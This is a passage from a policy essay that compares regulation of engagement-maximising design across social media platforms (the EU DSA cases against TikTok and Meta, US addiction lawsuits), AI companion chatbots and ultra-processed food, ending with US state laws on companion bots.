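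Amazon's settlement with the FTC changes how people join and leave Prime, and the agency can inspect those changes. Amazon can still measure how many subscribers it keeps and test designs to keep more of them. The FTC's settlement over Genshin Impact's loot boxes had the same limit, since it regulated what the publisher showed players but let the publisher set the odds.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

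The European Union has a rule specifically against manipulative interfaces, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). It prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating an interface in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Under the law's preamble, the distortion can be "either on purpose or in effect", so a regulator can act without evidence that the company intended it. This standard would suit chatbots, which can learn manipulative behaviour that nobody at the company chose.

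Article 25 covers fewer services than its wording suggests. It applies to online platforms, which the law defines as services that store what users provide and spread it to the public. Social networks and marketplaces qualify, but a retailer selling its own goods does not, and small companies are exempt. Private conversations with a companion are not spread to the public. Character.AI's public library of user-written characters might make that part of the service a platform, but it is unclear whether Article 25 would then cover what a character writes in a private chat.

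Article 25 also has a gap because it excludes practices already "covered by" the EU's data protection law or its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the consumer law that contains the test of material distortion. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) reports that a review of EU consumer law raised concerns about this exclusion. Lawyers read "covered" in two ways. If it means that the directive applies to a practice, Article 25 never protects consumers from commercial manipulation, since the directive applies to nearly everything a business does to sell to them. If it means that the directive prohibits the practice, Article 25 applies to any manipulation that the directive permits, but examples are hard to think of.

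The Commission has not resolved the question. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including a deceptive design under Article 25. X's blue check mark had once shown that the company had verified an account's owner. X later sold the mark, and the Commission found that users could still mistake it for proof of identity. The decision did not discuss the overlap with consumer law.

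Some scholars think the older directive is the better tool. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that it already prohibits interfaces that use behavioural data to make people spend more time on a service, either as undue influence or under its general test. On this view, the DSA only complements the directive. The argument holds only if courts accept that continuing to scroll, like buying something, is a consumer decision the directive protects. The Commission's guidance supports that reading but does not bind the courts.

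### The addictive design cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission has based its addictive design cases on other parts of the DSA. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Both apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Character.AI has about twenty million worldwide, so it would be too small for either article to apply.

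One case ended quickly. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the video app in which users earned points for tasks such as watching videos and could exchange the points for vouchers. TikTok suspended the scheme within days, and in August its promise to withdraw the scheme permanently from the EU became legally binding. TikTok could give up the rewards without changing its main product, which probably helps explain the speed.

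The other proceedings concern the companies' main products. In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings on features or algorithms that prolong use:

| Date | Service | What the Commission objected to | Changes it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations | Infinite scroll disabled over time, effective screen-time breaks, a changed recommender system |
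| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | The same features | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks, recommendations based less on engagement |
| 6 November | TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar, potentially harmful videos | Recommendations based on what users say they want, with less weight on signals such as viewing time |

Another set of findings, in July, concerned the safety of minors' TikTok accounts.

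In the February case, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had ignored important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It also found that TikTok's time limits were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent, ByteDance, hoped to take in $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion.

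The November case comes closest to challenging a training objective. TikTok's algorithm learns from what people watch and recommends more of the same, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials argue that hundreds of videos in a row about what someone eats in a day are harmful, even though a single one may be harmless. One official described the case as "addressing a business model" built on engagement. Officials also called it EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. It is the first to focus mainly on them, but the European Commission had already asked Meta in July to make its recommender less dependent on engagement.

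The investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. According to one official, they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". They also tested TikTok's remedies and found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Regulators can therefore learn a lot about an optimized system from its behaviour. But TikTok recommends videos from a shared pool that investigators can watch and classify, whereas a companion writes new text for each user.

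TikTok's own experiments may provide stronger evidence. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which showed that TikTok had withheld safety changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. The changes were meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Companies use control groups to measure the effect of a change, and a regulator could use the same comparison to see how much exposure the older design caused. The review also shows that TikTok had a safer design ready and kept some users on the older one, including a 16-year-old who later died by suicide.

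None of these cases has reached a final decision. Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) points out that the November findings also have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. It is uncertain how soon a binding decision could follow. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) notes that X received its fine about seventeen months after the preliminary findings. At that pace, the first TikTok decision would come in July 2027, the Meta decision in December 2027 and the decision in the November case in April 2028, not counting any appeals.

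The same essay argues that the findings would probably not survive in court. An authority can punish a company only if the company could have foreseen what the law required, and Articles 34 and 35 do not mention infinite scroll or autoplay. The Commission could have issued guidelines on addictive design first, as it did for the protection of minors, but it went straight to enforcement. The essay describes the preliminary findings mainly as leverage, because Meta and TikTok may offer a redesign to avoid years of litigation.

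This objection is stronger against some parts of the cases than others. A platform could not easily have deduced from "effective mitigation measures" that autoplay must be off by default. But Article 34 expressly requires platforms to consider the design of their recommender systems, and the law's preamble mentions interfaces that may cause addictive behaviour. If TikTok had figures on children's use at night and left them out of its risk assessment, it would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known they were relevant. The Commission may therefore find it easier to defend a fine for a poor assessment than an order to adopt a particular design.

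### The Los Angeles verdict

American plaintiffs face a different obstacle in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields internet companies from liability for what other people post. A user who blames videos for an illness will therefore usually lose, so lawyers for social media users have argued that the injury comes from how the companies built their products.

The first such case to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who said a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her psychological problems. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which they argued made use longer and less intentional. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in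 appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, had settled before the trial for undisclosed sums.

Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict and denied both companies a new trial in early June. Both appealed in July. The $6 million is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar suits are pending, and the appeal could decide whether plaintiffs can keep design separate from content.

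The separation between design and content is easiest to defend for a feature that works the same way whatever people watch. Autoplay, for example, can keep a child awake whether the videos are about football or self-harm. But the companies can reply that nobody would stay for an endless feed of dull videos, so the content also helps keep people watching. The separation is even harder to defend for a recommendation algorithm, because its function is to choose content.

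Judges have disagreed about which claims can proceed. In parallel federal litigation in 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged defect separately. She allowed claims about weak parental controls, missing tools for users to limit their own time, and accounts that were hard to delete, but held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive engagement.

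Section 230 is a weaker defence for AI companion companies because the company's own model, rather than another person, writes the replies, including any that beg a user to stay. The company can still point out that a user wrote the character, but it is more likely to argue that the replies are protected speech.

### Engagement targets as evidence

KGM's lawyers used Meta's internal goals to show that the company wanted people to spend longer on its apps. The jury saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, aimed to raise time spent by a double-digit percentage. A later document listed milestones for average daily use of Instagram, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that Meta used to give its teams targets for time spent but had since changed its approach.

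Such targets are useful in a negligence case, where a plaintiff has to show that the company should have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care. They make it hard for the company to claim that long sessions were an accident. They don't prove that the sessions made a particular person ill, and Meta's lawyers attributed KGM's troubles largely to her home life. Almost every business wants customers to use its product more, so a target hurts the company's defense mainly when there is also evidence that the company knew who its product was harming.

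Some of this evidence is already public for companions, because researchers at Meta and Chai have published papers on how they made their chatbots more engaging. A plaintiff suing either company could learn from these papers what the company had optimized, but would still need a court order to learn what it knew about the effects.

### New Mexico's consumer protection case

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a suit that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in 2023. The state relied on its consumer protection law and focused mostly on the sexual exploitation of children on Meta's platforms. The jury found that Meta had made misleading statements about safety and had taken unconscionable advantage of children's inexperience. Meta said it would appeal. A separate claim that its platforms were a public nuisance went to the judge.

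The sums differ so much because they were calculated differently. KGM's jury had to value the harm to one person and then decide on a punishment. New Mexico's law allows up to $5,000 for each violation, and the jury counted thousands of them. The state did not have to prove that Instagram caused any particular child's illness. It could instead compare what Meta told the public with what Meta's staff told each other. The same approach could work against a companion developer that publicly denies optimizing for engagement while its internal records show otherwise, but it would not work against one that keeps quiet about its aims.

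### The Character.AI suits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with the company's chatbots. The suit also named the company's founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed, including product liability, negligence and deceptive practices. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included not confirming users' ages and not giving them a way to report harmful content. Conway also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

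The ruling established only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a case. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the design was defective, and no court examined how the company trained its models. In November 2025, before the settlement, Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. The lawsuits probably contributed to that decision, although regulators were also putting pressure on the company.

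### Manipulative design as a product defect

In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, summarised in Steigman's *Addictive by Design?* (2026), the legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero argues for building on this approach. Gordon-Tapiero would let users sue over features that encourage addiction, as design defects, and over a failure to warn them of emotional harm. The paper argues that courts should treat companion software as a product, because otherwise people would have no adequate remedy and companies would have too little reason to make companions safe. It adds that lawsuits would set safety standards and bring out information that could help legislators write better laws.

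Under a common American test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and if omitting that alternative made the product unreasonably dangerous. An engineer might testify, for example, that moving a car's fuel tank would have prevented a fire and cost only a few dollars. For a companion trained for engagement, the obvious alternative is the same companion without that training. Chai tested its chatbot with and without a reward model, so a court could see that the alternative was practical and how much use the company would have lost. But Chai measured only use. A plaintiff would also have to show that the alternative would have been safer, and nobody has published a test of that.

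Whether the law of defective products applies at all is disputed. American courts have traditionally applied it to physical things, not to the ideas people get from them. In 1991, a federal appeals court held that the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia were not a product, after two people relied on the book to decide what was safe to eat and became seriously ill. Conway's distinction between an app's defects and its ideas follows the same logic. The distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, but harder to apply to a reply such as "You're leaving already?", because the reply is both an expression and the output of a system that may have selected it to prolong the conversation.

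Causation would probably be the hardest thing to prove in many cases. People who are already lonely or distressed may use companions more, and the four-week trials found little lasting harm on average. A court can compensate one person without proof of an average effect, but it needs evidence about that person, usually private chat logs and competing expert witnesses. Liability is therefore better suited to severe injuries than to small losses of time or sleep spread across millions of users.

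A failure-to-warn claim would be easier to win but could achieve less, because a company might respond by adding a one-sentence warning to the sign-up page and leaving the model unchanged.

Gordon-Tapiero hopes that lawsuits will bring out information, but this also depends on cases reaching trial, or at least on documents becoming public. The Los Angeles jury saw Meta's emails about time spent, and reporters in the courtroom could describe them. The Character.AI settlements produced no comparable record of how the company chose its models. Damages are also of limited use against a company that can't pay them. CBS News reported that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, nine months after it agreed to settle.

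## Food engineered to be overeaten

Regulators have better evidence on overeating than on overuse of feeds or chatbots, because researchers can house volunteers on a hospital ward, control every meal and weigh the leftovers. But researchers still disagree about which property of a food makes people eat too much of it, so a legislature that wants to restrict such foods has to take a side when it defines them.

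### Thresholds for hyperpalatable food

Fazzino, Rohde and Sullivan (2019) proposed a numerical definition of hyperpalatable food that many researchers now use. A food qualifies if it passes both thresholds in any one row of this table, which follows the summary in *Hyperpalatable Foods Consumption in a Representative Sample of the General Population*:

| Type | First threshold | Second threshold | Examples |
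|---|---|---|---|
| Fat and salt | Over 25% of calories from fat | Sodium at least 0.30% of weight | Bacon, hot dogs, pizza |
| Fat and sugar | Over 20% of calories from fat | Over 20% of calories from sugar | Cake, ice cream |
| Starch and salt | Over 40% of calories from carbohydrate, not counting sugar or fibre | Sodium at least 0.20% of weight | Bread, crackers, popcorn |

A typical 28-gram bag of plain salted potato crisps has 160 calories, 10 grams of fat, 13 grams of starch and 150 milligrams of sodium. Fat has 9 calories per gram, so it supplies 90 of the 160 calories, or 56%. Sodium makes up 0.54% of the weight. The crisps therefore meet both thresholds in the first row. They fail the third row because starch, at 4 calories per gram, supplies only 33% of the calories. With 80 milligrams of sodium, the crisps would no longer be hyperpalatable, even with the same fat and calories.

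According to *Are All Ultra-Processed Foods Created Equal?*, the researchers based these thresholds on 75 foods that earlier studies had discussed as highly palatable, not on measurements of how much people ate. The foods fell into three clusters, and the researchers set each threshold near the lowest value in its cluster. The thresholds captured 70 of the 75 foods. When the researchers applied them to 7,757 solid foods in an American government database, 62% met them.

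*Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*, a 2026 critique, calls the idea of hyperpalatable food circular because researchers define these foods by nutrient combinations linked to overeating, then explain the overeating by the foods' palatability. It also cites a review which found that palatability affects what people eat but not how much. Circularity is a fair criticism of the term "hyperpalatable", but researchers can test the nutrient thresholds by feeding people meals above and below them.

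The thresholds are also practical because anyone can apply them with a nutrition label and a calculator. *The Italian food environment may confer protection from hyper-palatable foods* used them to compare countries and reports that 196 of 205 American cookies qualified as hyper-palatable, but only 14 of 27 Italian ones did. The Italian sample is small, and salty snacks and frozen pizza did not differ significantly between the two countries. Still, manufacturers can evidently sell cookies that stay below the thresholds.

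### Ultra-processed food in three definitions

The ultra-processed category comes from Nova, a food classification that Carlos Monteiro and other Brazilian researchers began developing in 2009. *Paracelsus Weeps* (Klatt, 2026) illustrates Nova's four groups with corn. Plain corn is in the first group, and salt, a culinary ingredient, is in the second. Salted corn chips are in the third. Cheesy corn chips with an artificial flavour and a preservative are in the fourth, the ultra-processed group.

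Klatt, a nutrition researcher, objects that an additive makes a food count as ultra-processed whatever the dose or the risk. Two brands of chickpea pasta have similar nutrients and go through the same grinding and extrusion, but one counts as unprocessed and the other as ultra-processed because it contains pea starch and xanthan gum. By Klatt's reading, unsweetened almond milk is ultra-processed, while Lay's potato chips and sweet tea are not.

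Hyperpalatable and ultra-processed foods overlap heavily. *Nutrients or processing?* classified 2,665 British foods and drinks and found that 1,246 were hyperpalatable, of which four in five were also ultra-processed. But the remaining fifth is large enough to be a problem for a law that uses one category as a proxy for the other.

California's school food law, Assembly Bill 1264, combines the two approaches. The law, signed in October 2025, defines a food as ultra-processed if it contains an additive with one of several listed functions, such as an emulsifier, thickener, colour or flavour enhancer, and also has either a poor nutrient profile or a non-nutritive sweetener. A food has a poor profile if saturated fat or added sugar supplies at least 10% of its calories, or if it has at least one milligram of sodium per calorie. Schools will have to remove only the ultra-processed foods that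 the state's health department decides are "of concern". The department has until June 2028 to decide, schools begin phasing those foods out in July 2029, and a ban on selling them in schools follows in 2035.

The federal government published its first draft definition of ultraprocessed foods on 2 December 2026. Zimmerman (2026), in *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods*, reports that certified colours and non-nutritive sweeteners automatically put a product in the category, while preservatives and ingredients that modify flavour or texture may do so, with some exemptions. Infant formula and any food that meets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) definition of "healthy" are exempt.

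In *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods*, Mayne (2026), a former FDA official, reads the draft as covering any product with an added thickener, such as yogurt thickened with pectin, a fibre that occurs naturally in citrus fruit. The yogurt would not qualify for the "healthy" exemption if it had more than 2.5 grams of added sugar.

The definitions can classify the same product quite differently. The yogurt in this table is a hypothetical low-fat product with pectin, 150 calories and 3 grams of added sugar.

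| Product | Hyperpalatable | Nova: ultra-processed | California | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain salted crisps | Yes | No | No | Apparently not |
| Soft drink with sucralose | Not covered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low-fat yogurt with pectin | No | Yes | No | Yes, on Mayne's reading |

Of the three products, only the crisps meet the definition based on overeating. They are also the only product that no definition based on additives covers.

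The federal draft has no direct legal effect yet. ABC News' *Trump administration proposes new school lunch rules* (2026) reports that it is for research only and does not state that ultra-processed foods harm health. The Consumer Brands Association, a trade group, complained that the definition covers more than 70% of the American food supply, according to Inquisitr's *Trump administration proposes first U.S. definition of ultraprocessed food* (2026). The government's own dietary guidelines advise against "highly processed foods", which they define separately and more broadly, according to Food Fix's *Trump administration pledges policy to match dietary guidelines*.

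Officials have discussed labeling foods as ultra-processed. Mayne expects years of litigation if they try, because a mandatory warning is compelled speech under the First Amendment and would need strong evidence about the individual product. The existing evidence is mostly about whole diets, and the FDA considers the additives safe as currently used. Mayne says no country has yet required the words "ultra-processed" on food labels.

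### What the feeding trials found

Most studies linking ultra-processed food to illness are surveys, and people who eat a lot of it differ from others in income, sleep and much else. In the first randomized trial, Kevin Hall, then at the US National Institutes of Health, and colleagues housed 20 adults on a ward for four weeks (Hall, Ayuketah et al., 2019). Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on a minimally processed one, in random order. The researchers offered roughly twice as much food as people needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. They matched the meals offered on the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

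People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet.

Studying twenty people on a ward for two weeks can't show what happens to shoppers over years, and the researchers couldn't hide from participants which diet they were eating. Another limit is that the trial compared two whole diets, which differed in many ways. Participants rated them about equally pleasant, which counts against taste as the explanation, but they ate the ultra-processed meals faster. Those meals also contained little fibre, so the researchers dissolved fibre in the drinks to make the diets match. Excluding drinks, the ultra-processed food had nearly twice as many calories per gram.

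Later trials tried to separate these properties. In a second inpatient trial, Hall's group compared a minimally processed diet with three ultra-processed ones. In late 2024 Hall presented interim results from 18 participants:

| Ultra-processed diet | Extra calories a day, compared with the minimally processed diet |
|---|---|
| Energy-dense and hyperpalatable | About 1,000 |
| Energy-dense but mostly not hyperpalatable | About 800 |
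| Neither | Little difference |

On these figures, calories per gram account for most of the overeating and Fazzino's thresholds for a smaller part. Both estimates come from few people and could change in the full results. The third diet is striking because about 80% of its calories still came from ultra-processed food.

How fast people eat also affects how much they eat. Teo and colleagues (2022) served 50 people four lunches that were either soft or hard and either minimally or ultra-processed. People ate 26% fewer calories from the hard lunches than from the soft ones. A Dutch group that included Ciarán Forde then kept 41 people on ultra-processed diets and changed only the texture. Participants ate about 370 fewer calories a day when the food took longer to chew.

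A British trial suggests processing may still matter somewhat. Dicken and colleagues (2025) had 55 adults follow national healthy eating advice for eight weeks with ultra-processed food and eight weeks without it. They lost weight on both diets, about 1% of body weight with ultra-processed food and 2% without it.

Together, the trials make it likely that people overeat many ultra-processed foods because they are soft and calorie-dense. The federal draft measures neither property. A producer could remove every listed additive from a soft, calorie-dense snack, and people would probably eat just as much of it. Klatt similarly objects to using the category to drive reformulation (changing a product's composition in response to a rule), because removing the additives from many sugary drinks and packaged snacks would leave the properties with known risks in place.

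### The comparison with tobacco

*From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food* (Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt, 2026) argues that ultraprocessed foods should be regulated more like cigarettes. Gearhardt is a psychologist who helped create the main questionnaire for food addiction, and Brandt is a historian of the tobacco industry. They contend that food manufacturers borrowed tobacco companies' methods, such as adjusting the dose of a rewarding ingredient, as cigarette makers did with nicotine, and speeding up its delivery. They say the resulting food drives compulsive eating and disrupts the body's regulation of appetite. The Milbank Memorial Fund, which published the paper, summarises its recommendation as treating these products as addictive, engineered substances and using tobacco control as a model (*Ultra-Processed Food Manufacturers Are Applying Tobacco Industry Methods to Drive Overconsumption*,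 2026).

There is some evidence of a direct link between tobacco companies and food engineered to be overeaten. Philip Morris once owned Kraft and General Foods, and R.J. Reynolds owned Nabisco. Fazzino and colleagues (2023) found that foods from tobacco-owned brands were 80% more likely than others to pass the starch-and-salt thresholds between 1988 and 2001, and 29% more likely to pass the fat-and-salt ones. This doesn't establish that the owners ordered the recipes. By 2018, most of the difference had disappeared because other companies' foods had become similar.

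The addiction claim rests largely on behaviour. Gearhardt's questionnaire covers cravings, failed attempts to cut down and continued eating despite harm, and about 14% of adults meet its threshold. Gearhardt and DiFeliceantonio (2022) point out that the US Surgeon General judged tobacco addictive in 1988 on similar behavioural grounds, namely that it causes compulsive use, alters mood and reinforces its own consumption. On this view, a food can be addictive even if no one has identified a substance in it that acts like nicotine.

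Martin Warren of the Quadram Institute, a British food research centre, warned that the 2026 paper risks overreach. He asked whether ultra-processed foods are addictive in the way nicotine is, or mainly exploit learned preferences and convenience. Darcey and colleagues (2025), from Hall's former group, gave 50 adults an ultra-processed milkshake high in fat and sugar and scanned their brains. They found no significant average rise in dopamine, the signalling chemical that addictive drugs typically release in large amounts. However, the scanner may miss small rises, and responses varied a lot between people. *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* raises a question for anyone who blames industrial engineering: if the combination of nutrients hooks people, why wouldn't a home-made cake with the same nutrients do so too?

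The tobacco comparison is stronger when applied to how companies design food, because they can adjust a recipe to make people eat more whether or not the food acts on the brain like a drug. Tobacco policy is an awkward model in one respect, because people can't give up food the way they can give up cigarettes.

### The suits in Philadelphia and San Francisco

In December 2024, Bryce Martinez filed suit in Philadelphia against eleven food companies over the type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease he was diagnosed with at 16. The complaint described the industry's links with tobacco at length. A federal judge dismissed the case in August 2025 because the complaint did not connect particular products to his illnesses. Beveridge & Diamond's *Food Litigation Watch* takes the ruling as a sign that courts will require facts about specific products, not a general critique of processing.

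Such facts are hard to provide. Martinez would have had to reconstruct years of meals containing many companies' products, then separate each product's effect from those of the rest of his diet, inherited risk and lack of exercise.

Even good statistics on the whole category might not be enough. Suppose heavy eaters of ultra-processed food develop diabetes 1.4 times as often as light eaters, and that the food causes all of the difference. For every 100 cases among light eaters there would be 140 in an equally large group of heavy eaters, and only 40 of those would be extra. In symbols, with R as the ratio of the two risks, the share of cases that the exposure accounts for is roughly

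(R − 1) / R,

which here is 0.4 / 1.4, or 29%. An American civil court usually asks whether the product more likely than not caused the illness, which in these terms requires R to be above 2. For smoking and lung cancer R is around 20, and the share is 95%. Lawyers who hope to repeat the tobacco litigation therefore face a much weaker link between product and disease, spread over thousands of products.

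A year later, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, took a different route by suing over unfair business practices and public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. Food Processing's *San Francisco Sues 10 Makers of Ultraprocessed Foods* (2025) notes that the defendants, among them Coca-Cola, Kraft Heinz and Nestlé, are essentially the same companies. The city alleges that they knew their products would make people sick (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025).

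The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Food Wars and the Courts Part II* (2026) explains that, under these claims, the city does not have to prove that particular people became ill from eating certain amounts of particular foods. New Mexico avoided the same problem by suing Meta under the state's consumer law. The remedies are also collective: public education about health risks, subsidies for distributing other food, and limits on marketing to children. The Petrie-Flom Center compares the case to a suit over advertising for toddler milk, which has survived most of the attempts by the manufacturer, Abbott, to have it dismissed.

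San Francisco still has to persuade a court that the companies' conduct contributed to the harm, and that "ultra-processed food" is a clear enough category to support an order. National Law Review's *Ultra-Processed Food Manufacturers Face New Litigation Challenges in California and Beyond* (2026) reported in July that the term had no legal definition. California's school law and the federal draft now each define it, but differently, and the companies can quote the federal statement that the draft definition implies no finding of harm.

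### Trans fat, the British sugar levy and Chile's labels

Food rules have worked best when they targeted a property of the product that a laboratory could measure. Producers then knew exactly what to change, inspectors could check a sample from any shop, and nobody had to settle whether the food was addictive or whose illness it had caused. Three such rules have good evidence behind them. Trans fat limits ban an ingredient, the British levy taxes one, and Chile requires a warning and imposes several restrictions.

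Industrial trans fat forms when manufacturers partly harden vegetable oil with hydrogen, which makes the oil last longer. It raises harmful cholesterol and lowers the protective kind. In 2003 Denmark limited it to 2 grams per 100 grams of fat in any food. Stender and colleagues bought the same fast food and snacks before and after the limit. A meal that contained 30 grams of trans fat in 2001 contained less than 1 gram by 2005.

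New York City restricted trans fat in restaurants from 2007. Angell and colleagues (2012) collected receipts from fast-food customers and found that the average lunch had 2.4 grams less trans fat than before, and only about half a gram more saturated fat. Some other counties in New York State adopted similar rules. Brandt and colleagues (2017) compared counties with and without them, and found that hospital admissions for heart attack and stroke fell by an additional 6.2% where the rules had applied for at least three years. Counties that adopt such rules may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with trans fat's effect on cholesterol. The FDA later banned partially hydrogenated oils nationwide, while Mayne was at the agency.

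These limits removed one harmful ingredient that customers could not taste, but they did not make anyone eat less. Removing such an ingredient is easier than changing what makes a food appealing.

The British Soft Drinks Industry Levy does affect the appeal. Since April 2018, companies have paid according to the sugar in each drink. The original rates were:

| Sugar per 100 ml | Levy per litre |
|---|---|
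| Less than 5 g | None |
| 5 g to less than 8 g | 18p |
| 8 g or more | 24p |

The levy gave producers a reason to change their recipes, which a flat tax on soft drinks would not have done. A company that cut a drink's sugar from 10 grams per 100 ml to 4.9 saved 24p a litre, and the government had announced the plan two years ahead, which gave companies time to reformulate. The maker of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, cut its sugar from 10.3 grams to 4.7, while Coca-Cola kept its original recipe and paid the levy.

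Scarborough and colleagues (2020) tracked the drinks sold on supermarket websites. By early 2019, 15% of the drinks subject to the levy had more than 5 grams of sugar, compared with the 49% expected from earlier trends. Much of the change came before the levy took effect.

The effects on what people bought and on health are less certain. Rogers and colleagues (2023) estimated that a year after the levy began, households were buying 2.7% less sugar in drinks than expected, but slightly more drinks. Another study by the group found 8% less obesity than expected among girls aged 10 and 11, but no clear change among boys or younger children. An effect on girls alone is hard to explain, so the evidence for a change in weight is much weaker than the evidence for a change in recipes.

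Producers also cut sugar only to just below the threshold. The maker of a drink with 4.9 grams of sugar pays nothing, and would gain nothing more by cutting to 3. In response, the government will lower the threshold to 4.5 grams from January 2028.

Chile's law, in force since June 2016, covers the whole packaged food supply. A product with added sugar, salt or fat must carry a black octagon for each limit it exceeds, with the words "high in" sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories. The limits tightened in stages, and by 2019 the limits for solid food had fallen from 22.5 to 10 grams of sugar and from 350 to 275 calories per 100 grams. The calorie limit is based on energy density, the property that mattered most in Hall's second trial. The crisps in the earlier example have about 570 calories per 100 grams, so they get an octagon even though none of the three definitions of ultra-processed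 food covers them.

Schools can't sell a product that has an octagon, and companies can't advertise it to children under 14. Producers therefore have several reasons to keep a product below the threshold for the label.

Reyes and colleagues (2020) found that the share of products exceeding at least one limit fell from 51% to 44% in the first stage, with the largest cuts in sugar and sodium. Taillie and colleagues (2021) followed household purchases and estimated that calories bought from products with octagon labels fell by 24%. Total calories bought fell by only 3.5%, because people bought more of other products. Chile introduced the labels, the marketing limits and the school rules together and nationwide, so these studies compare purchases with earlier trends and can't isolate the effect of each measure.

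| Rule | What an inspector measures | What producers did | Best-supported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish trans fat limit | Industrial trans fat as a share of fat | Replaced the oil | Trans fat in a test meal fell from 30 g to under 1 g |
| British levy | Sugar per 100 ml | Reformulated to just below 5 g | Share of drinks above 5 g fell to 15%, against 49% expected |
| Chilean octagons | Sugar, sodium, saturated fat and calories per 100 g or 100 ml | Reformulated some products | Calories bought from labelled products fell by 24% |

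The nearest equivalent in games is publishing loot box odds, which can be checked against results. The food rules went further by giving companies a reason to change the number as well as disclose it. It is much less clear whether a companion's model has any property that an auditor could measure as reliably as sugar.

### What replaces the sugar

Producers who remove an ingredient usually replace it with another. British drinks companies kept their products sweet with sucralose, aspartame and similar sweeteners. In Chile, the share of products containing such sweeteners rose from 38% to 44% after the law, which did not limit their use (Zancheta Ricardo et al., 2021).

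The evidence on replacing sugar with sweeteners is mixed. In randomized trials pooled for the World Health Organization, people who used sweeteners ended up about 0.7 kilograms lighter than those who did not. In long-term surveys, people who consume more sweeteners are more likely to develop diabetes, though this may be because people who are already gaining weight switch to diet drinks. In 2023 the organization advised against using sweeteners to control weight, but made the advice conditional because of this uncertainty. The swap is probably an improvement for a child who would otherwise have sugary drinks every day, but it does not reduce a preference for very sweet drinks and may help maintain it.

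Rules that measure different things can also push producers in opposite directions. A British company that replaced sugar with sucralose to avoid the levy now sells a drink that the American draft would automatically classify as ultra-processed. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. used a soft drink with sucralose as his example of an ultra-processed product when he explained the draft.

Companion developers could make a similar substitution by replacing conversation length with another target, such as Chai's retries. Chile's regulators reduced this problem by setting four limits at once, but they did not limit sweeteners.

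## The first laws on companion chatbots in the United States and China

A sugar levy works because an inspector can measure grams of sugar per 100 ml. Legislators had no such measurement when they wrote the first laws on AI companions, and most of their rules cover what a company must tell users and how its chatbot must respond in a crisis. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of this kind that twelve American states had passed by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

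### What the twelve laws require

All twelve laws require companies to tell users clearly that they are talking to AI. Some require the notice only at the start of a conversation, while others require it again during long ones. Washington also requires companies to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human. All twelve laws require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Oregon also requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot should do if someone keeps expressing such thoughts after seeing the crisis information.

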